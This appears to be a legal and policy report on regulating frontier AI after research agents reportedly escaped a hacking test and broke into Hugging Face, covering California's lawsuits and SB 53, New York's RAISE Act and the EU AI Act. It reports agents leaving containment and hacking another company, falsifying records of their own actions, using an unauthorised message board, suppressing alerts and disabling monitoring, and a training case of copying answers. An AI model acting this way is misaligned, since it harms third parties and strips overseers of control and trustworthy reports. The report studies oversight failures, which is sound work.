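A California judge decides whether conduct is a public nuisance by weighing its harm to the community against its social value. OpenAI can argue that tests like ExploitGym are valuable because they show what a model can do before criminals get hold of it. If courts made such tests too risky to run, developers might release models without knowing how dangerous they were.

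But California can ask that OpenAI keep running its hacking tests behind better barriers, with someone watching. The judge would then weigh the danger of poor containment against the burden of improving it, rather than against the whole value of testing. OpenAI's own findings help the state, because if its product safeguards would have detected the attack, working monitoring already existed. OpenAI had reasons to switch off safeguards that would have stopped the models from hacking at all, but it could perhaps have kept monitoring that raised an alarm without blocking them.

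In one respect, the case fits nuisance law better than the lawsuits over lead paint and opioids did. The defendants in those lawsuits argued that they had sold a lawful product and could not control what happened to it afterwards. OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone. It ran the model on systems it controlled, chose the safeguards and could have stopped the test at any time.

The state's case is weaker on harm to the public. So far the victims have mostly been particular organisations, and Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to the tests. Bonta's argument depends partly on possible future harm, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Courts can stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs, but a judge will want evidence that the threat is real and still exists.

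OpenAI can reply that it has fixed the problem. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. But an agent got out on 20 September, after the company had started to make these changes, which makes this reply less convincing. So does OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which Bonta cites in his complaint, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

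### Does consumer law fit?

California has a different argument under each part of the Unfair Competition Law: fraud, unlawfulness and unfairness.

The fraud argument is the simplest. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. If OpenAI made a statement that specific, the events of June and July are good evidence that it was false. If it said only that it takes safety seriously, a judge may find those words too vague to mislead anyone. Either way, the safety standard would be whatever the company had promised. OpenAI could comply in future by promising less, unless another law required it to publish its safeguards.

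The argument that OpenAI acted unlawfully depends on showing that it broke another law. A small nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued on this basis on 29 September, seven weeks before Bonta. It relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing computers without authorisation, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from doing this again.

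Intent would be difficult to establish, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody there knew about the attack until a week after it ended. LASST could argue that the agents were OpenAI's tools and that the company is responsible for their deliberate acts, as it might be for a human employee's. OpenAI could answer that a law against intentional hacking does not cover an accident, however careless. That defense would be weaker for later incidents, because by then OpenAI knew what its agents might do.

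Unlike Bonta, LASST must also show that it has lost money or property, but it says that, as far as it knows, nobody has hacked it. It may still qualify under a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling in a case the California Medical Association brought against the insurer Aetna. The court held that an organisation can meet the requirement by spending resources to respond to an unfair practice that threatens its mission, not counting the cost of the lawsuit. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has said it will not take legal action. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

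Unfairness is the most flexible of the three. A judge could find testing unfair even if OpenAI had said nothing false and broken no other law. But the word is so broad that the judge would weigh harms and benefits much as in a nuisance case, and the standard would give a company little guidance when planning a test. Together, the two claims give California a good chance of getting some kind of hearing on OpenAI's methods, but neither establishes how many barriers a developer needs or how quickly it must respond to an alert.

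### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Most of the states' legal action against OpenAI in 2026 was about ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued first, on 1 June, after its officials reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, named five OpenAI entities and Altman personally, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

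Florida's suit has ten counts. Four are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, as the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reported. Two are for negligence and two for product liability, covering defective design and missing warnings. The other two are for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

Less than two weeks later, news came out that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI. Their subpoena covered advertising, data practices and the treatment of minors (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*, 2026). The company said it was cooperating and would engage constructively with the states (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In October, eight more states sued. They accuse OpenAI of harming children and of deceiving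 adults with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Consumer law fits these cases much better than it fits the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI sold or gave a product to the people who say it hurt them, and made claims to them about that product. The remedies are also easier to specify, because a judge can order a company to check users' ages or display a warning without deciding how anyone should train a model. The states will have the most difficulty proving causation, since a person who harms themselves after talking to a chatbot may have had many other troubles.

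On 28 September, Florida attorney general Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. Among other things, it would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face attack and quoted Paul Christiano's warning about the risk of losing control of AI.

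Florida's standard is much stricter than California's. California wants OpenAI to test more safely, but Florida would let an outsider veto a new model even if OpenAI's management, its board and the SSC all wanted to go ahead. Florida's standard would also apply from the start of development, not just before a release.

Uthmeier argues he needs to show only that the state will probably win. A private plaintiff would also have to prove that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm, but Uthmeier says that under Florida law the state does not have to when a statute expressly allows injunctions (WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026)). It is unclear whether the judge has ruled. The statute Uthmeier cites allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", so even if he wins, OpenAI could face restrictions on what it offers Floridians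 but go on training models in California.

On 25 September, OpenAI reported that it had voluntarily stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, because of the escape five days earlier. Pusateri said the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but Florida wanted someone other than OpenAI to judge whether it did.

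In November, a group of nonprofits went further and sued to halt the development of frontier AI. To win, they would have to persuade a judge that developing such models is itself unlawful, however carefully a company tests them. A judge willing to order better monitoring might well leave a ban to legislators. If the nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law, they also face LASST's problem of having to show that they lost money or property.

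### How a court could set testing standards

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Detrow and Myrow that the judge in California's case could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards, and that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened.

An order would have to be specific enough for OpenAI to know whether it was complying. Suppose the judge required OpenAI to stop a test automatically whenever a monitoring tool found an agent somewhere it should not be, and to get written approval from someone outside the research team before restarting. The alert on 27 June would then have stopped the run, and someone outside the team would have had to approve the resumption on 7 July and explain why it was safe. The agent that escaped on 20 September would have been outside its test environment for minutes instead of two hours.

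The judge would probably base many of the order's details on OpenAI's own plans. The company has already announced stronger isolation, better alerts and a more centralised response to incidents, and would struggle to argue that these measures were unreasonable. OpenAI can abandon a voluntary plan when it becomes inconvenient, but it would have to ask the judge to change a court order, and could be in contempt of court if it ignored one.

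Some of the causes would be harder to address by court order. OpenAI found that its training may have rewarded models for getting round obstacles by unintended means. In one case, an agent got credit for copying an answer it was supposed to work out. A judge can order a company to keep agents off the internet, but nobody could write a clear order to train models without a tendency to cheat. An order about containment could also go out of date quickly as models improve. The judge might appoint an expert to check compliance and recommend changes, but the expert would then in practice set much of the standard.

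Litigation would take a long time. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. A trial could be years away, and OpenAI could appeal. A temporary injunction would be quicker, but Bonta would have to convince a judge before most of the evidence was available.

The parties could also settle. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and investors would rather not buy into an unresolved case that might restrict how the company develops its products. Bonta used similar commercial pressure in 2025. In a settlement, he could ask for terms a judge might hesitate to impose, such as outside audits of test environments or a duty to report every escape to his office within 72 hours. If the judge entered the settlement as a judgment, Bonta could enforce it in court without proving the original case.

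OpenAI would have some bargaining power too. It could offer to accept strict terms as a model for the industry, which would fit its complaint about being singled out. Or it could insist that the terms lapse once Congress passes a law. If it settled before trial, the public might never see the records that explain why testing resumed on 7 July.

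## California's SB 53 and the safety rules companies write for themselves

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on nuisance and consumer laws that long predate frontier AI. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, was written for companies like OpenAI, but the claims CBS News describes do not include a breach of it. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety standard, and the state can punish the developer for departing from it.

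### What SB 53 requires

Before SB 53, California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of their recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

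The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and the risks from models used only internally, but there is no minimum standard for any of them. The law covers only catastrophic risks, roughly the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

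When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

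In the example of the 97% filter, releasing the model is a violation if the developer's framework promises 99%, but probably lawful if it promises "appropriate" filters. A developer that had promised 99% could apparently also lower the figure and release the model the next day, because it has 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons for the change. The change might embarrass the developer, but the law doesn't require its reasons to be good.

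Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is less than a day's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The law does not mention court orders to stop a release. The attorney general could perhaps seek one by using a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful act in an Unfair Competition Law case, but no court has ruled on this.

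Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

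SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. A company that punishes one of them has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done so even without the report. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it. At OpenAI, this could give directors information about testing that does not depend on managers' briefings.

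### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about the law came about a month after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required.

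The missing safeguards were supposed to protect against misalignment, for example by catching a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project thought a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

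OpenAI weakened its case somewhat by conceding that the framework was "ambiguous" and by explaining its reading in the safety report released with the model instead of amending the framework beforehand. The same report described the launch as "activating the associated safeguards", which a reader could easily take to mean all the safeguards that go with a High rating. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, also one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, wrote that, based on the relevant documents, the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

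Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes it harder to accept a confident claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

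If Bonta had sued, OpenAI's good faith would have helped only against a claim that it had misled the public. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not apply to the duty to comply with the framework, so a judge would have had to decide what the framework meant. That decision could have gone either way. Judges often interpret ambiguous contracts against the party that wrote them, and SB 53 calls for a liberal reading that serves its purposes. But judges are also reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a rule that it could reasonably have understood differently.

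No state investigation, penalty or lawsuit over the release has become public. Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI kept the model on the market under its own reading. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place, this time because of the Hugging Face attack.

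Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when it likes, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### OpenAI's second framework

SB 53 gives companies that want to avoid such disputes a reason to write more carefully, but also to promise less. Because an attorney general can check detailed promises and vague ones are almost impossible to break, the most cautious developer may run the greatest legal risk if it publishes strict rules and once falls short of them.

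On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as a separate policy. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one, and comparing the two largely supports this.

The two frameworks differ most clearly on models that reach the most dangerous level. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar top level for cybersecurity, but its rule for that level is about release. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI "may" also approve further development when the risk is acceptable,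 which might imply that development has to wait when it isn't, but the document contains no promise to stop.

The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. The newer text provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. That wording probably satisfies SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its approach to outside testing but not to do any. OpenAI would still have to disclose, with each release, to what extent outsiders were involved.

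The Preparedness Framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's newer framework covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. SB 53 specifically asks developers to address that danger, so OpenAI could hardly have left it out. But the words "in some cases" let OpenAI decide which cases count, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

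OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also loses some formal responsibility. Under the Preparedness Framework, it determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the new framework, its recommendations inform, "as available and appropriate", the company's justification for accepting a risk. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document, and the Safety and Security Committee sees the important ones.

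The newer framework is broader in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and has a separate set of levels for loss of control. But the manipulation section has no levels, and OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control levels as exploratory.

OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. There is a reasonable case for keeping the framework separate from legal requirements, because lawyers would soon delete the ambitious parts of a policy if every sentence could lead to a penalty. OpenAI continued to use the framework, for example when it paused some of its work on Astra in August.

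The important change is that the state can enforce less. Before May, as Nolan described it, the commitments in the Preparedness Framework were legally binding. Now, if OpenAI had continued with Astra without pausing, Bonta would have struggled to find a sentence in the Frontier Governance Framework that it had broken. A case over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been equally hard to bring, because the newer document does not tie specific misalignment safeguards to a level of cybersecurity risk. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could still be penalised for lying about the Preparedness Framework. But that is harder to prove than a broken promise, and good faith is a defence.

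OpenAI may have needed something like the second framework even without the dispute, because the document also serves as the public summary that the European Union's code of practice calls for. The timing therefore doesn't show that OpenAI wrote it because of the dispute. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* attributes the problem to a system in which companies are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against".

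Less than a week after publishing the new framework, OpenAI proposed national rules in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The plan would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and base federal law on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology calls "reverse federalism". Companies across the country would then need a framework, and the stronger center's testing might catch what they miss. But companies would have the same reason to promise less as they do under SB 53, unless Congress also wrote some of the standards itself.

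### Was the Hugging Face attack a reportable incident?

Most people would call it a critical safety incident when AI agents escape from a test and break into another company. Under SB 53 it is doubtful. The law recognises four kinds:

- Somebody gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury. There were no reported injuries.
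- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the dangers on the law's list, but nothing reported about this attack suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. OpenAI lost control, but again there were no reported injuries.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception.

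The last of these comes closest. Some of the agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions, and they used a message board OpenAI had never authorised. The test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion for tests probably does not apply. OpenAI could reply that breaking through a barrier isn't deception, and that the falsified records were a small part of what happened. It could also argue that an attack with no known injuries does not show a higher risk of killing 50 people. The state could answer that agents able to take over another company's servers might do the same to a hospital's.

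Newsom's office seems to have thought the law needed fixing. His September executive order asked experts to consider adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

The state would have learned little from a report on the attack itself. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, so the 15-day reporting deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. A report on the earlier warnings would have been far more useful, but even if staff had treated the 27 June alert as a reportable incident, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

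Bonta might do better with the framework than with the incident rules, because even a cautious framework contains a few statements that can be checked. In the Frontier Governance Framework, published six weeks before the attack, OpenAI said that it continuously monitored its environments and ran models in isolation "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. Yet Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI could say that these passages were about protecting its models from theft, and that it did isolate the models but the isolation failed. Bonta could answer that the passages describe how OpenAI runs its models, whatever the purpose.

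### California moves towards setting the standard itself

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom's order of 18 September directed officials to publish the criteria for the assessors by 1 May 2027 and to finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

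The order also gave state agencies and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They were to consider placing independent assessors inside companies' labs, having outsiders verify safety frameworks, and requiring a "kill switch" that could shut down a dangerous model. Newsom had vetoed a kill-switch requirement two years earlier, and the order did not impose one.

The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would reverse the basic design of SB 53. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for every company, and independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

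In the filter example, California could then require 99% from every developer, and a developer could no longer escape by promising less. But officials would have to choose the right figure and keep updating it, since a standard that was strict in January might be useless by June. SB 53 leaves that work to the companies because they know their models best.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes several proposals to address weaknesses in the current law. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees. If the 27 June alert had counted as an incident, a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 June, almost two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. This assumes somebody at OpenAI had recognised the alert's importance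 that day, because the deadline runs from discovery.

The experts also wanted the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers would not choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. State assignment would reduce that pressure, but auditors would still depend on the companies for access to models and staff.

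None of this was law by early December, and SB 53 still applied as the legislature had passed it in 2025. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to decide whether to sign them. The report's release in the same week as Bonta's lawsuit put more pressure on OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, only after agreeing with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.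 As in California, large developers must write and publish their own safety frameworks.

Companies will have to report incidents faster in New York than in California, within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, but it rises to $3 million for later ones. Developers have to register with the state by 1 January through an online portal that opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

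Enforcement may be the bigger difference. California's attorney general has to handle SB 53 cases in addition to the office's other work. New York is creating a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which Davis Polk expects to enforce parts of the law alongside the state's attorney general. The office can also make rules and might be able to require more detail than "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI would then have to choose whether to adopt a stricter framework only for New York or everywhere.

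## The EU's code of practice, Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, including American ones. Unlike California under SB 53, the EU can examine a model itself, demand changes and take the model off the market. In 2025, the EU published a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

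### What the Act and the code require

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the content used to train it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Because the most powerful models may pose "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control, Article 55 also requires their developers to evaluate them, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

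Article 55 is short and general, so the code supplies the detail. A panel of 13 independent experts drafted it (World Internet Conference, 2025), including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (Bertuzzi, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Developers, academics and civil society groups also took part (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

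A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It must test for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, while California allows 15 days for a critical incident. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both the EU and California.

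As in California, the developer chooses its own thresholds, but the AI Office doesn't have to accept them. If a company's framework only requires its filter to stop 97% of harmful requests, the AI Office can conclude that this leaves too much risk under Article 55 and demand a better filter. It can't block a release in advance, though, so the model might already be on sale by then.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it could owe about $6 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Lawfare gives a lower cap of 1% for companies that withhold information, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3%, which matches Article 101 as the EU adopted it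 in 2024. If a company offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can instead make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

### Who signed, and why Meta didn't

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. No Chinese developer is on the European Commission's list.

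Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must show that they comply "through other means", which leaves them to explain how their measures satisfy each duty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signing was expected to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

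Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in July 2025. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the scope of the Act and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said that AI stakeholders helped design the code and that signing it would give developers "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

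Virkkunen has the better argument on legal uncertainty. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, and the Act's wording is much vaguer than the code's, so Meta probably knows less than the signatories about what will satisfy the AI Office.

Meta's complaint about scope is stronger. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, but the requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the code. Yet in November 2026, Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act itself requires developers to use external experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the AI Office takes the same view, it will hold Meta to part of a code that Meta refused to sign. Meta could challenge this in the EU's courts and would have a reasonable case.

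xAI accepted that the Act and the code had "a portion that promotes AI safety" but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It also thought other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The safety chapter may have been easier to accept because it lets each company choose its own thresholds. On copyright and transparency, xAI has to prove its compliance in some other way, as Meta does on everything.

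The industry's third objection is that the rules are a burden, making companies hire lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late. Virkkunen replied, as reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that competition has become so fierce that without the rules companies might release products they haven't tested enough.

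The EU did give way on some of the Act's other rules. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

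### The AI Office's first four months

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if these fail. The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

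Virkkunen said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty others had received questions about copyright and training data. That fits the total of more than 30 in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not said whether Meta was one of them.

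OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

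By early December, the AI Office had announced no formal investigation or fine against any developer under these rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

The first two companies likely to face formal proceedings both signed the entire code. Meta, whose model also hacked another company during a test, has faced no visible penalty for refusing to sign. The difference in treatment may reflect how serious the incidents were, but it gives other companies little reason to sign.

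The AI Office also has few people for the job. In the spring of 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, European civil society groups point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

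### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, so its lawyers can argue that the Act doesn't apply to the attack.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act would not apply to careless testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market.

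People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this theory because it covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. But it applies to providers of models on the market, and a judge would have to reconcile it with the exemption. The Commission's case would be easier against a model that the developer later sold, or was already selling when it escaped. If the companies win this argument, the EU's rules on testing will depend largely on what developers volunteer to do under the code.

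### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, is built into Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for editing photos, and users began asking it to undress pictures of real women and children. The requests surged on 31 December after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. In nine days, Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 images showed children.

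xAI's signature on the safety chapter made little difference. Images like these are not among the four dangers that every signatory must test for, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act. Governments had to use other laws:

- The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it should have sent the Commission a risk report first, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The fine could be as much as 6% of turnover.
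- Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The law covers images that people share on X, but not everything that a standalone chatbot makes for one user.
- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI on 14 January and two days later sent a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. State law already prohibited sexual deepfakes made without consent, so he was on firmer ground than the attorneys general who later told OpenAI to stop its hacking tests.

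Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, by temporarily blocking Grok.

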